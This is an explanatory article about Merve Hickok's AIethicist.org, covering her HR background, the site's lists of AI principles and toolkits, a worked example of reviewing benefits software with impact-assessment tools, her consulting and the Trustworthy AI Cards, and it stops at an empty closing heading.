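# AIethicist.org: Merve Hickok's AI ethics resource site

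## Who Merve Hickok is and why she founded AIethicist.org

AIethicist.org is a website of links to published work on AI ethics, the study and practice of deciding how people should build and use AI systems. Merve Hickok founded and runs it. She spent most of her career in corporate human resources and now works on AI policy. The lists are free to read, and her consulting and training business uses the same site.

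The best description of AIethicist.org comes from Explore AI Ethics, a directory of websites on the subject, which lists it as a website of resources that Hickok created and maintains. The careers network WeAreTheCity called it a "global repository" in an early speaker profile, *Merve Hickok*, and the nonprofit ForHumanity called it a "platform" in a page also titled *Merve Hickok*.

Almost everything known about why Hickok started AIethicist.org comes from Hickok herself, who has told the story in interviews. Her short biographies on university and conference websites share so many phrases that most of them were probably based on one text, so agreement among five of them is little better evidence than a single biography.

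### Principles, frameworks and toolkits

AI principles are short statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that a government, company or other body says should guide AI. A framework turns principles into steps, roles or questions for an organization. A toolkit is an aid, such as a checklist, worksheet or software package, for applying principles to one system.

Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants. The company might promise in its principles to treat applicants fairly. It would use a framework to name the manager who has to approve the software and to settle what she must ask the vendor first. An analyst could use a toolkit to check how often the software passes men and women on to interview. The American Civil Liberties Union's Algorithmic Equity Toolkit and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist are real examples of toolkits. Both appear in Ethical AI and Librarianship's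 *AI Frameworks, Guidelines, Toolkits*, an entry in a resource guide at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee.

These documents multiplied quickly in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of ethical principles and guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, while no African or South American country had issued its own.

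The 84 documents repeated many of the same principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. But the writers often meant different things by the same word. For transparency, some wanted developers to publish source code, and others wanted them to disclose how they used data or where a system fell short. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues mention a suspicion, already current in 2019, that companies were using such nonbinding commitments to avoid regulation altogether.

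Others also responded, as Hickok did, by making lists. Salesforce's *Frameworks, Tool Kits, Principles, and Oaths* (2019), which the software company began in January 2019, advises readers to check the dozens of existing tools before inventing their own. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), a searchable database that the Berlin nonprofit launched in 2019, held about 170 guidelines by April 2020 (the organization gives 173 on one page and 167 on another). That is twice the Zurich researchers' count, but the two projects had different rules for what to include, so the gap is a poor measure of growth. AlgorithmWatch found that only a few of the guidelines came with any mechanism for oversight or enforcement.

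### From recruitment to AI ethics

Hickok studied international relations and political science and has no technical degree. She went on to work in human resources and sales. According to most of her biographies, she spent more than 15 years in senior roles at Fortune 100 companies. In an undated podcast interview with Fiddler, a company that sells software for monitoring and explaining AI models, she said she had spent almost twenty years at such companies, including a decade at Bank of America Merrill Lynch. WeAreTheCity also lists the hotel company Marriott as an employer and mentions projects in more than 20 countries.

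In Women in AI Ethics' *AI Ethics Profiles & Career Journeys* (2024), a booklet of first-person accounts, Hickok writes that she became responsible for the bank's diversity recruitment and recruitment technologies in 2010. She compared the bank's practices with those of its peers, dealt with HR software vendors, and built ties with minority student groups and specialist careers services across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She writes that she learned from these groups and services how certain technologies and practices affected different people. This led her to read about emerging technologies and social justice, and she eventually founded the site.

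She gives a more personal reason in the same booklet. At a discussion on diversity advocacy, participants had to reflect on the privileges they did and did not have, and on how their lives had differed as a result. As an immigrant and a woman of color, Hickok could point to places where she had needed to work harder than others, but she also noticed things she had taken for granted. She says this exercise, which she does not date, inspired her to join the field.

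By the time of the Fiddler interview, she was working for High Sierra Industries, a social enterprise in northern Nevada that develops learning systems for people with intellectual disabilities. Her job there largely covered information security and compliance with the privacy and security rules of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. She had also founded Lighthouse Career Consulting. Early profiles name it alongside AIethicist.org without describing its work, and her more recent biographies omit it.

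Hickok told Fiddler that her views on AI ethics came from both HR and her work with people with disabilities. She reasoned that people act on biases they may not notice, and often find reasons for a decision only after making it. People also write the algorithms and train them on data about other people, so she thought a system that depends on past data and processes it at great speed could enlarge an existing injustice. She did not expect AI to fix discrimination for people, but she thought a system's output could also make them look at a pattern in their own decisions and argue about it.

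In *Why was your job application rejected*, a guest article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hickok (2020) applies the argument to hiring stage by stage. A recruiter advertising a job on a careers platform picks criteria such as seniority or degree. The software stores those criteria and suggests them next time, so past choices become the default. Candidates who have mostly clicked on junior posts become less likely to see senior ones. The platform's advertising algorithm then narrows the audience further by predicting who will click. For this last step, Hickok cites an experiment by Carnegie Mellon researchers in which Google showed an advertisement for a coaching service for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to a male group and 318 times to a female group.

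The software then ranks the applicants who get past that stage. A recruiter who sees one candidate scored at 95% and another at 85% may never open the second application, and may not look beyond the first page of ten names. Hickok did not think recruiters were fair before the software arrived either, and hiring models learn from past hiring decisions. She cites a review of 24 field experiments, run between 1990 and 2015, that found no improvement over 25 years in how employers treated Black applicants.

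The article synthesizes other people's research, and its evidence is uneven. The Google experiment, for instance, concerned advertisements for a coaching service and did not show who got hired. Hickok adds a recruiter's knowledge of the process, including dull details like how many names fit on a screen. It is a little surprising that she doesn't describe a particular product that went wrong at the bank, either here or in her accounts of her career. She seems to have drawn on her experience there more for her questions than for evidence.

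### A reading list for other people

The best source on why she made a website of links is House of Ethics' 2021 *An interview with… Merve Hickok*, in which she says the site grew out of frustration.

Hickok had been researching the problems of AI systems for her own benefit, reading about different aspects of bias, the opaqueness of the systems, and how principles translated into frameworks. She wanted to get the bigger picture and a range of perspectives, and distill them into something practical, but she kept going "down the rabbit hole".

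The field of AI ethics was new and publications were appearing quickly, and Hickok found it hard to tell the objective ones from promotional work. The many technical papers also put off people who were interested in the subject but did not know where to begin. So she decided to put together a curated list for people trying to understand the concepts better and for people doing academic research on them. In 2021 she called the site a "living website", which she updated every month and where she also shared her own webinars, podcasts and articles.

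The complaint about promotional work is plausible. Companies were the largest single group of issuers in the Zurich count, and 24 of the 84 documents addressed the issuer's own members, employees or immediate circle. A company's AI principles can be sincere and still be partly advertising. A list helps with this only if its maker can tell sincere commitments from advertising, and Hickok does not explain in the interview how she did this. Her list of principles does include corporate commitments from Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Ethical AI and Librarianship's *AI Principles*.

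Her concern for beginners matches her own history. She told Women in AI Ethics that her first work on recruitment technology intimidated her because she thought her lack of a technical background would be a problem. The more she read and discussed, the more she saw the work as asking critical questions and listening to people. In April 2022, she still saw the same fear in others. She said on *Merve Hickok on Using AI Responsibly at Work*, a podcast episode from the Society for Human Resource Management, that practitioners who are not engineers assume they could not possibly ask a vendor the right questions. Her own experience of that fear gave her an obvious reason to make a list that starts from the subject rather than the mathematics.

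Hickok's 2021 and 2024 accounts are reasonably consistent, since one is about how she came to the field and the other is about why she made a list. But she gave both after the site was running, and nobody else has published an account of the founding to compare with hers.

### Why "ethicist" and not "ethics"

House of Ethics also asked Hickok about the site's name. She said she wanted to draw attention to the people, and the human decisions, behind the technology. "Ethicist" refers to a person, while "AI ethics" can sound like a property of the machine. In her view, AI systems have no values or moral compass of their own, and what they do results from choices people made.

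Hickok's second reason was that she thinks organizations need a dedicated ethics role while they are still working out how AI affects people and institutions. She added that ethics remains everyone's responsibility, and that the person in the role organizes and mobilizes teams so that change comes faster and with more accountability. She describes the daily work of the role in a separate essay. Her "moonshot dream" is that the role becomes obsolete because asking ethical questions and putting human rights first have become second nature to everyone on a project.

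This is an unusual hope for someone who sells advice on the subject, but she has been fairly consistent about it. On the SHRM podcast, she recommended that employers with nothing in place bring in someone like a chief ethics officer to start training and governance. She said they should ultimately want standing committees drawn from several disciplines. That goal is more modest than second nature, but it also treats the single ethicist as a starting point.

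The job title "AI ethicist" was fairly new when Hickok adopted it. An August 2019 article listed on the World Economic Forum's *Thomas Davenport* page had to explain what an AI ethicist does, and reported that employers had begun creating such jobs. The title requires no exam or license. In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, the philosophers Frank and Klincewicz treat it as an open question who counts as an AI ethicist and what qualifications one should have. Hickok had two degrees in politics and a career in HR. That was enough preparation on her view that the work is mostly asking good questions, though someone who thinks an ethicist needs training in moral philosophy would disagree.

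### When the site began

Hickok's profiles and interviews give no founding date for AIethicist.org. The Wisconsin guide has a creation date field for each resource, but the field is blank for her lists of principles and of frameworks and toolkits.

The earliest firmly dated mention of AIethicist.org is in Hickok's article on hiring algorithms, which the Montreal institute published on 12 July 2020 and which introduces her as the site's founder. She was described the same way when she sat on a panel at Fiddler's Explainable AI Summit on 21 October 2020. The undated Fiddler podcast could be older than either. Its host says that the effects of California's privacy law, the CCPA, are already being felt, but this does little to date the episode because the law passed in 2018 and took effect in January 2020.

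The site existed by July 2020, but its launch date has to be inferred. In 2021, Hickok said the reading that frustrated her happened "years ago", which suggests she did it in 2019 or earlier, though the website may have come later. A flood of new publications also seems unlikely before 2017, when there were only about ten sets of guidelines to find. A launch between 2017 and mid-2020 would fit everything she has said, but only the later limit is certain.

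### Her other posts

Hickok is also President and Research Director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a policy organization separate from AIethicist.org. CAIDP educates AI policy practitioners and advocates in more than 120 countries and advises international organizations, according to TU Wien's page *Merve Hickok*. She teaches data science ethics as a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information and is affiliated faculty at the university's Ford School of Public Policy, according to the School of Information's page *Merve Hickok*. She also advises the university's institute for data science and AI on the responsible use of both.

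## What the site collects and how its lists are organized

AIethicist.org groups its links into collections, each a page on one theme. Outside sources describe two of them, "AI Principles" and "AI Frameworks, Guidelines, Toolkits", in some detail. A third is for books and podcasts. Ben Bland, who made his own list of AI ethics books, links to it under the title "Algorithmic Bias Books, Ethical AI Books, AI Ethics Podcasts", and that title is the only firm evidence of its contents.

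The principles collection mixes documents of very different standing. According to a June 2025 description in Ethical AI and Librarianship, it includes the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's 2021 recommendations, the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI and the G7's Hiroshima framework. It also has national strategies, statements for particular sectors, and the corporate commitments mentioned earlier. The G7 began its Hiroshima work in 2023, so Hickok was still adding to this page at least two years after she described the site to House of Ethics.

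The title of the frameworks collection groups three kinds of document together. This is reasonable, since *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) notes that people use "toolkits", "guidelines" and "blueprints" largely interchangeably for anything meant to turn AI ethics into design practice.

### The saved copy of the frameworks page

The fullest record of the frameworks collection is an undated copy saved on Dropmark, a service for keeping and sharing links and files. The copy dates from the end of April 2024 or later, because it lists the draft Generative AI Profile that NIST, the US standards agency, released then. NIST published the final version in July, but the copy may be from after that, because the page also has another outdated label. It calls NIST's AI Risk Management Playbook a draft, though NIST finished the playbook in 2023.

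There are 231 entries, counting each titled work separately even where a publisher has several in a row. The table sorts them by the name at the start of each entry.

| Named at the head of the entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits, professional bodies and standards bodies | 58 |
| Individual authors, mostly academics | 49 |
| Companies | 40 |
| Governments, regulators and intergovernmental bodies | 38 |
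| Universities and research centers | 23 |
| No clear publisher | 23 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The AI Now Institute, for instance, counts as a university center because it was part of New York University when it wrote the works on the list. The company figure is probably low, because the entries for Google's Facets and Microsoft's interpretML don't name the companies, and several papers listed under authors' names came from company research labs.

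Sorting the entries by kind is less exact because it relies mostly on their titles. About 40 entries are software, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago's Aequitas, which measure whether a model treats groups of people differently. Nearly 50 are papers and reports by named authors. Around 20 are checklists, self-assessment forms and "canvases" (worksheets with boxes for a team to fill in). Nine titles mention impact assessments. Most of the remaining half are guidelines, playbooks and standards.

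The entries are in loose alphabetical order. Thilo Hagendorff is listed under T, for his first name, but Allan Dafoe is under D, for his last. The Canadian government's impact assessment is under C for Canada, while the Dutch one is under G for Government of the Netherlands. Readers who know what they want can search the page, but a beginner, one of the readers Hickok had in mind, sees the American Civil Liberties Union first only because of its initials.

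Almost no entry has a description. Salesforce's list quotes a few lines about what a tool does, whereas Hickok usually adds at most a tag like "Open source Python toolkit". The two exceptions are Google's Dataset Search, where she notes that AIethicist.org only provides the link and "does not suggest that the datasets are free of bias", and Lens, a product of the AI governance company Credo AI, which has two sentences about how it standardizes the assessment of models and data.

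The saved copy of the collection covers many sectors, but it has no headings and is organized only alphabetically. Ethical AI and Librarianship calls the collection a "structured, multi-sectoral pathway" to trustworthy AI, which overstates its structure.

### Reviewing a benefits system with the list

Suppose a city official has to review software before the city buys it. The software predicts which benefit claims contain errors, so that caseworkers can check those first. She searches the frameworks page for "impact assessment", meaning a structured review of whom an automated system may affect and how, and gets nine results. Some are forms she could fill in, and others discuss such forms, including a law article on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Three of the nine suit a public body particularly well.

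One is AI Now's procedure for public agencies, described in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) and modeled partly on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies prepare. Before committing to a system, the agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system" and then discloses the system's purpose, reach and planned start date. Next, it assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and proposes how outside researchers will access it. The steps must follow that order. The public can comment on the disclosures, and people can challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use that the agency has failed to correct.

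The timing is useful to the official because she can still negotiate changes or stop the purchase before the city signs. Reisman and colleagues would also have her review systems the city gets for free. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police without charge, which made it less visible to the city council.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that federal departments must complete for automated decision systems. The May 2026 version has 106 questions. Of these, 65 measure risk, for up to 169 points, and 41 measure mitigation, or what the department is doing about the risk, for up to 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score; otherwise the risk score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage, puts the system at one of four levels, from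 little or no impact (up to 25%) to very high impact (above 75%). The level determines which safeguards the department has to adopt.

If the city's software scores 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, it is at Level III, high impact. If the official can also claim 62 mitigation points, she just clears the 80% threshold of 61.6. The risk score then drops to about 81, or 48%, which puts the software at Level II, moderate impact. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at Level III.

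Under the instructions, users choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know the answer to a question. On risk questions, a system whose vendor won't explain its data could therefore get a lower risk score than one whose vendor does. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns more generally that errors in such scores, and misreadings of them, can create new risks, especially when a tool has little documentation.

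The Dutch assessment is closer to a plan for a series of meetings. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) has four parts: why the organization wants the algorithm, what goes into it and how it works, how staff will use it, and which fundamental rights it affects. A table assigns 16 roles to these parts. The project leader, the legal adviser and an employee who knows the field, such as an experienced caseworker, take part in all four, while a citizen panel takes part in only one.

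This takes time. In an interview that the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published about its pilots, Straatman conceded that the document's 95 pages can be daunting, though about three quarters of them are explanation. She also said that the person leading the sessions must be objective, which rules out the project's own manager. The government found in the pilots that municipalities sometimes use the same algorithms and could coordinate their assessments better. The official might save weeks by first asking whether another city has already reviewed this product.

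She has to work out a good deal alone. The list has no advice about where to start, and the Canadian entry has no note that the tool is compulsory for federal departments there but would be voluntary for her. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and a federal directive covers their access to proprietary systems. She would need to find her own city's rules on benefits, privacy and appeals, and make sure the contract provides access to the software.

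A finished example would help her too. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, describes random manual checks of claims where the department expects no change. Her city could copy that safeguard, because if it only reviews the claims a model picks, it will never find out what the model missed. Departments publish these results on a government portal a few clicks beyond Hickok's link, but a newcomer would have no reason to know that.

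The official's hardest problem may be her own boss, if the head of the benefits department has already promised the mayor savings. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) analyzed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that they mostly treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even while calling for wider participation. Few gave guidance on how to involve other people or deal with power inside an organization. The researchers chose the 27 for variety, so the findings may not represent toolkits in general. Still, the list probably won't help the official much in telling her boss no.

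### Selection and upkeep

In the saved copy, the frameworks page does not separate objective work from promotion, although the difficulty of telling them apart was one of Hickok's reasons for starting the list. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft have 23 entries under their own names, and nothing distinguishes these from the work of regulators or academics. The page also lists a framework for building trust in AI from BSA, the software industry's trade association. Another entry is an auditing tool from pymetrics, a company that sold algorithmic tests for screening job applicants, a use of AI that Hickok had criticized in 2020. The longest description on the page is for Credo AI's product, and it reads like the company's own marketing.

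Including vendors' tools is defensible when the software is open source, as much of it is. An analyst can try IBM's fairness toolkit on her own data, whatever IBM's motives were in releasing it. This defense does not cover IBM's Watson OpenScale or Amazon's SageMaker Model Cards, which are parts of commercial products. Labeling such entries with a single word, such as "vendor", would have helped readers considerably. The disclaimer on Dataset Search suggests that Hickok knew a link can look like an endorsement, so it is a little strange that she wrote only one.

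Selection matters because other people treat lists as evidence. Wong and colleagues took a toolkit's appearance in lists made by practitioners as one sign that practitioners probably used it. They do not say which lists they consulted.

Hickok's record on upkeep is better, though mixed. A single saved copy cannot confirm the monthly updates she described in 2021, but the inclusion of the NIST profile shows that she was still adding entries in 2024 or later. However, the latest year printed beside any entry is 2021, and only one of the 231 titles mentions generative AI, even though the copy was made well over a year after ChatGPT appeared. She seems to have built most of the page by 2021 and added a little since. Both "draft" labels on NIST documents are now out of date.

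One advantage of bare links is that they have less text to go out of date. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has an entry, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, that describes the Canadian questionnaire properly but lists 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, the counts from an older version. Hickok's entry gives only the tool's name, which is still correct.

### AlgorithmWatch's inventory

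Hickok could have given her lists more structure, as AlgorithmWatch did with its inventory of 167 guidelines. Each entry there has a country, a type of publisher, an enforcement label and usually a year, and visitors can filter the results. AlgorithmWatch calls a guideline a "binding agreement" if the issuer can sanction people who break it, and a "voluntary commitment" if the issuer promises to comply without naming any consequences. A "recommendation" is addressed to others, or asks for measures that the issuer cannot carry out itself.

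Only eight entries in the AlgorithmWatch database are labeled "binding". One is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the rule behind the questionnaire, so the city official would have seen its status at a glance. Another is Google's external advisory council on AI, which the company dissolved in April 2019, about a week after announcing it. Sorting documents by enforcement is useful, but the labels need continued checking because the bodies responsible for enforcement can be dissolved.

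AlgorithmWatch last updated its inventory of AI ethics guidelines in April 2020 and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. It had built the database without dedicated funding, and its attempts to crowdsource the work had failed. The inventory remains online as an archive, but it is too old to include UNESCO's 2021 recommendations or anything from the Hiroshima process. Hickok's lists include both, probably in part because of their looser design. One person can paste in a title and a link much faster than a team can classify a document by how its issuer enforces it.

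### Whether voluntary guidelines do anything

This effort could be misplaced if the documents have no effect. In an early review of its own collection, AlgorithmWatch found that most of the documents were voluntary and that few had recommendations or examples for putting their principles into practice. When an organization commits to ethics guidelines but has no mechanism for governing itself, AlgorithmWatch thought it fair to assume "mere window-dressing" until the organization proves otherwise. A collection could then do slight harm by making such documents seem important.

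The same review conceded that a public promise is "not meaningless", because employees, advocacy groups and academics can try to hold the organization to it. In an essay for the inventory, Gießler and Haas of AlgorithmWatch went further, arguing that guidelines shape what people expect of a technology. They pointed out that companies and institutions now discuss bias and fairness almost by default when they introduce AI systems. It is hard to know how much of that is due to guidelines, since newspaper stories about biased systems could have had the same effect.

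Hickok accepts most of the objection. Speaking to House of Ethics in 2021 about the EU's proposed AI law, she called ethics "voluntary governance" and said there are limits to what companies, and even governments, will commit to if left to themselves. She did not think the market could regulate itself well enough to fully protect human rights, and she welcomed the law. But she thought compliance alone was not enough, because societies change and people need a moral compass to challenge both the technology and the law.

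The Dutch assessment is some evidence for her position. The Netherlands developed it in 2021, when the EU's law was still a proposal. The law as passed requires an assessment of fundamental rights for certain high-risk AI systems, and NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, reports that an updated version of the tool now matches that requirement. After feedback from users, the new version is also simpler, with the guidance in a separate document. Dutch officials had therefore already tried out a form by the time they needed one. The company statements in Hickok's principles collection fit her position less easily, since a promise to be fair contains no questions that a later law could require someone to answer.

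## Consulting, training and the Trustworthy AI Cards

The city official reviewing benefits software had to work out for herself which assessment to use and then persuade her boss. Hickok sells help with problems like these. According to her University of Michigan biography, she advises "C-suite leaders" (chief executives and other top managers) and trains public and private organizations in Responsible AI development, due diligence and governance. Responsible AI is the part of AI ethics that deals with the roles, checks and rules an organization uses to govern its own AI systems. Due diligence means investigating a system and its vendor before committing to either.

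An early ForHumanity profile gives more weight to teaching, describing Hickok as an independent consultant, lecturer and speaker who works on "capacity building" and awareness and who taught AI and ethics at RMDS Lab. In March 2026 the business directory DirJournal listed the site as a professional service for AI governance consulting, training and policy development. The listing, *AIethicist.org* (2026), is unverified and has no client reviews, and Hickok's own biographies do not mention policy development as a service.

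None of these descriptions mentions a client, a price or a result. They also don't make clear whether she mostly gives one-day workshops or spends months inside an organization.

Hickok's LinkedIn Learning course, *The EU AI Act for Developers and Technical Teams*, teaches developers how to tell whether the Act covers their system, which practices it prohibits, and what it requires on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and quality management, according to Loyola Marymount University's careers site. The listing has no date, but it presents the Act as binding law, so the course probably dates from 2024 or later. Anyone taking it may want to check how recent it is, because the Act's requirements take effect in stages. Hickok has no technical degree, but the course is about what the law requires of technical teams.

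### Ethics at every stage

On Fiddler's *Explainable AI Podcast*, Hickok complained that organizations treat ethics as an add-on, often considering it after they have calculated costs and benefits. In her view, every stage of a system's life involves an ethical decision, starting with whether to use AI at all.

Managers who want to build software that ranks job applicants first have to ask whether software should rank people for the job. If they go ahead, they have to define the problem, and "find people like our best salespeople" will produce a different system from "find people who can sell". They also choose the team, which Hickok wants to be diverse and to talk with the people the system will affect. When they choose the data, she warns that organizations often reuse data that others collected for other purposes, and so draw conclusions from "the data you have and not necessarily the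 data you should have". The managers also have to decide how to test the software, monitor it in use, and change it.

Hickok compares an AI system to a new employee, who has to explain how they reached their conclusions and can act alone only after earning their supervisors' trust. Even then, the supervisors keep asking questions. This is why she cares about explainability, the ability to show why a system produced a given result. She thinks it can also help reveal data tampering. Fiddler's host had a commercial reason to raise the subject, though Hickok said that explainable AI is "not the answer" by itself.

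Companies sometimes have to choose between ethics and profit or deadlines. Testing the ranking software properly on applicants with disabilities, for example, might take a month that the company doesn't have. Hickok also told Fiddler that ethics should never be traded off against profit or deadlines, because it is not an either/or. She was more realistic in *Lessons learned from AI ethics principles for future actions* (Hickok, 2020), where she conceded that responsible business models take money and time in the short term but argued that they lead to better products in the long term.

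### Applying the method to government purchases

Hickok's most detailed published advice is for governments that buy AI. *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights* (Hickok and Hu, 2024) begins with Randal Reid, a Black man who spent a week in jail after police in Georgia arrested him in 2022 for a theft in Louisiana, where he had never been. A Louisiana sheriff's office had run surveillance footage through commercial facial recognition software, which misidentified Reid as the thief.

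Under their proposal, an agency would first collect evidence that an AI system performs better than other methods and works in the setting where staff will use it. It would then assess how the system's assumptions and design might affect communities, and act to reduce any harm it foresees. If it can't, it shouldn't buy the system. The system must also be transparent enough for people to contest its results, including in court. (Reid needed legal help even to learn that software had identified him.) The agency would keep reassessing the system after buying it, perhaps at each contract renewal.

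These steps might have helped Reid. As far as Hickok and Hu know, the sheriff's office did not specifically assess the software's performance before buying it. But a more accurate product would not have been enough, since the police apparently arrested him without establishing that he had ever been to Louisiana. An assessment has to cover what officers do with matches as well as how often the matches are correct.

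Critics say strict requirements would complicate an already burdensome process and drive vendors away. Hickok and Hu reply that successful businesses are unlikely to abandon such a big market. That is probably true of Microsoft, but a ten-person company may not be able to afford the paperwork, which could leave a city with fewer vendors.

Hickok expanded the advice into a book, *From Trustworthy AI Principles to Public Procurement Practices* (2024), based on interviews with more than 20 procurement professionals. She warns officials that the usual process for buying software is not sufficient for AI. The table of contents, which the bookseller Lehmanns reproduces, roughly follows the life cycle she described to Fiddler. Chapter four includes "Is AI the solution?", chapter seven covers data and testing, and chapter nine covers the gradual decline of a system's performance. An appendix lists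 procurement questions by section, and busy officials would probably use this part most.

Hickok's latest article on the subject, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), discusses a December 2025 White House memo on how federal agencies should buy large language models. She objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate their own products, and that users' reports of bad outputs will usually reach only the vendor. She wants independent evaluation and a public channel for complaints. This is sound advice, since a vendor can tune a model to do well on a popular test without making it better at an agency's work. She is less reliable on the technology, writing that language models are not capable of causal reasoning. That was hard to defend in 2026, when they were routinely finding and fixing the causes of software bugs.

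### What an AI ethicist does

Hickok also wrote *What does an AI Ethicist do?*, a guide to the job published on Medium, and recommended it in her interview with House of Ethics. She wants organizations to have a dedicated ethicist for now, and everyone else to stay responsible too.

If nobody is responsible for AI ethics, each team can assume that another has checked the system, but giving somebody the job gives everyone else an excuse to stop checking. Several experts interviewed in *Responsibility is not only a role*, a chapter from the IT company Kainos, worry about the second problem. Ray Eitel-Porter of Accenture described larger technology companies that gave ethics to one person or team, and the rest of the organization then stopped thinking about it. Will Griffin of Hypergiant, an enterprise software company, said some rich companies hire the best ethicists and send them around the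 world to give talks, but never give them the authority to change a product.

Hickok's contribution to the Kainos chapter is a list of the ethicist's many job titles, including "chief trust officer" and "ethical AI lead". Griffin's test of whether the ethicist can get a product changed is probably a more useful way to tell if companies are hiring for show, though a skeptic could also see a sign of that in so many names for one job.

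Accenture's answer was to train everyone who works with data and AI, and to keep a central group of experts for difficult cases. This is close to what Hickok recommends, and it requires a lot of training, which she sells. Gerlinde Weger, an ethics consultant for the engineering body IEEE, told Kainos that employees already have too much to learn. She would rather add ethical questions to forms they already fill in, such as the risk profile that financial companies require for every project. This is cheaper and doesn't rely on employees remembering their training.

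Hickok hopes the job of AI ethicist will eventually disappear, but at least one employer seems to expect it to last. The UK Government's *Data and AI ethicist* sets out the role for its civil servants, with a senior grade and four ascending skill levels.

### The Trustworthy AI Cards

The Trustworthy AI Cards are a deck of 50 cards for teaching about the opportunities and risks of AI and how to govern it. According to their entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools, each card covers one concept in one of five categories: data, AI, generative AI, governance and society. A card has a definition, a question with an answer to start a discussion, an example use case and three further questions that seem to come without answers.

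A QR code on the deck leads to a members-only web page of further resources, which Hickok plans to keep updating. This is a sensible way to keep a printed product current, especially on generative AI, but part of what a buyer gets depends on her maintaining the page. It is unclear from the catalogue entry who counts as a member or whether membership costs extra.

The catalogue does not reproduce any of the cards. The one below is invented, but it has the parts that the OECD lists.

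| Part of the card | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Concept | Data drift (category: data) |
| Definition | The cases a system handles come to differ from the cases it learned from. |
| Opening question | How would we notice drift? |
| Answer | Compare the system's recent mistakes with its mistakes at launch. |
| Example use case | A shop's sales forecast fails after a competitor opens next door. |
| Further questions | What has changed since launch? Who checks? Who can switch the system off? |

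Suppose the city has bought its benefits software, and the official spends half an hour with a caseworker, a data analyst and a lawyer. They read the definition and try the opening question before looking at the answer. According to the analyst's figures, the software flagged 200 claims a month at launch, and 120 of them contained errors. Last month it flagged 200 again, but only 70 did.

Asked "What has changed since launch?", the caseworker remembers that the city rewrote its housing allowance in January. The software was trained on claims made under the old rules, so it now flags many correct ones. Caseworkers are checking 130 correct claims a month, up from 80, and those families may be waiting longer for their money. The lawyer then finds that the contract doesn't name anyone who can switch the system off. The team decides to ask the vendor to retrain the software and to give a named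 manager the power to suspend it.

The card contributed very little to this. The analyst already had the numbers and the caseworker already knew about the new rules, but they had had no occasion to put the two together. A team without an analyst, or with a caseworker too junior to speak up, might have learned only a definition from the same card.

CSIRO's *Card-based workshop*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, lists better communication as the benefit of such workshops and difficulty of scaling as the drawback. The design company IDEO made an earlier deck with a narrower purpose. IDEO's *AI & Ethics* (2019) describes four design principles and ten activities for teams developing data-driven products. Hickok's cards have a broader scope and would suit people who buy or oversee AI without building it, though a team that wants specific next steps might prefer IDEO's.

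In her 2020 paper, Hickok criticized tools and checklists for offering technical fixes to structural problems and drawing attention away from how companies make money. Cards about governance and society can at least prompt discussion of those subjects, but they can't make a manager respond.

Hickok belongs to an OECD expert group, but the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue, so the listing is not a recommendation. The catalogue also has a *Trustworthy AI Procurement Card*, which is easy to confuse with the deck. The card lists information that a buyer can require from a vendor, and it would have been more useful than the deck to the city's lawyer before the contract was signed.

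### Free lists and paid work

Hickok's free lists, paid services and post at CAIDP overlap in subject. This is common among experts and has advantages. Her interviews with procurement staff probably make her a better adviser, and the lists let people learn from her without paying.

Hickok's listed affiliations vary between papers. The 2020 paper lists AIethicist.org as her affiliation and cites the site as one of three online inventories of AI principles, so a reader can see the connection. She declared no funding or conflict of interest for that paper. The 2024 article with Hu lists both CAIDP and AIethicist.org, and the 2026 article lists only CAIDP. CAIDP's biography of her mentions that she founded AIethicist but omits her consulting, so a reader who first encounters her as the president of a policy organization may not realize that she also advises companies.

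Hickok has a possible financial interest in the rules she argues for. CAIDP wants the US government to require impact assessments and independent evaluation before it buys AI, and under that requirement more organizations would need training in due diligence. This doesn't make her argument wrong, and no source reports that a client has influenced her lists or CAIDP's positions.

In 2020 Hickok wanted readers of AI principles to look at who had paid for them, and in 2026 she wrote that the government cannot leave testing to "the very parties who benefit from the results". The same concern could apply to her consulting, because her biographies do not indicate whether any of the vendors on her frameworks page has been a client. This gap matters little to people who only use the free lists, since they can open the documents and judge them directly. But an organization that hires her to help choose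 a product should ask whether she has worked for any of the companies selling one.

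## Who has used the site and what it did for them

Hickok has said a good deal about who AIethicist.org is for, but its readers have published very little about it. Most of the evidence is links from other websites. A link shows that someone thought the site worth recommending, but it is much weaker evidence that they used the site themselves, and it can't show that the site changed how anyone worked.

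### Libraries and reading lists

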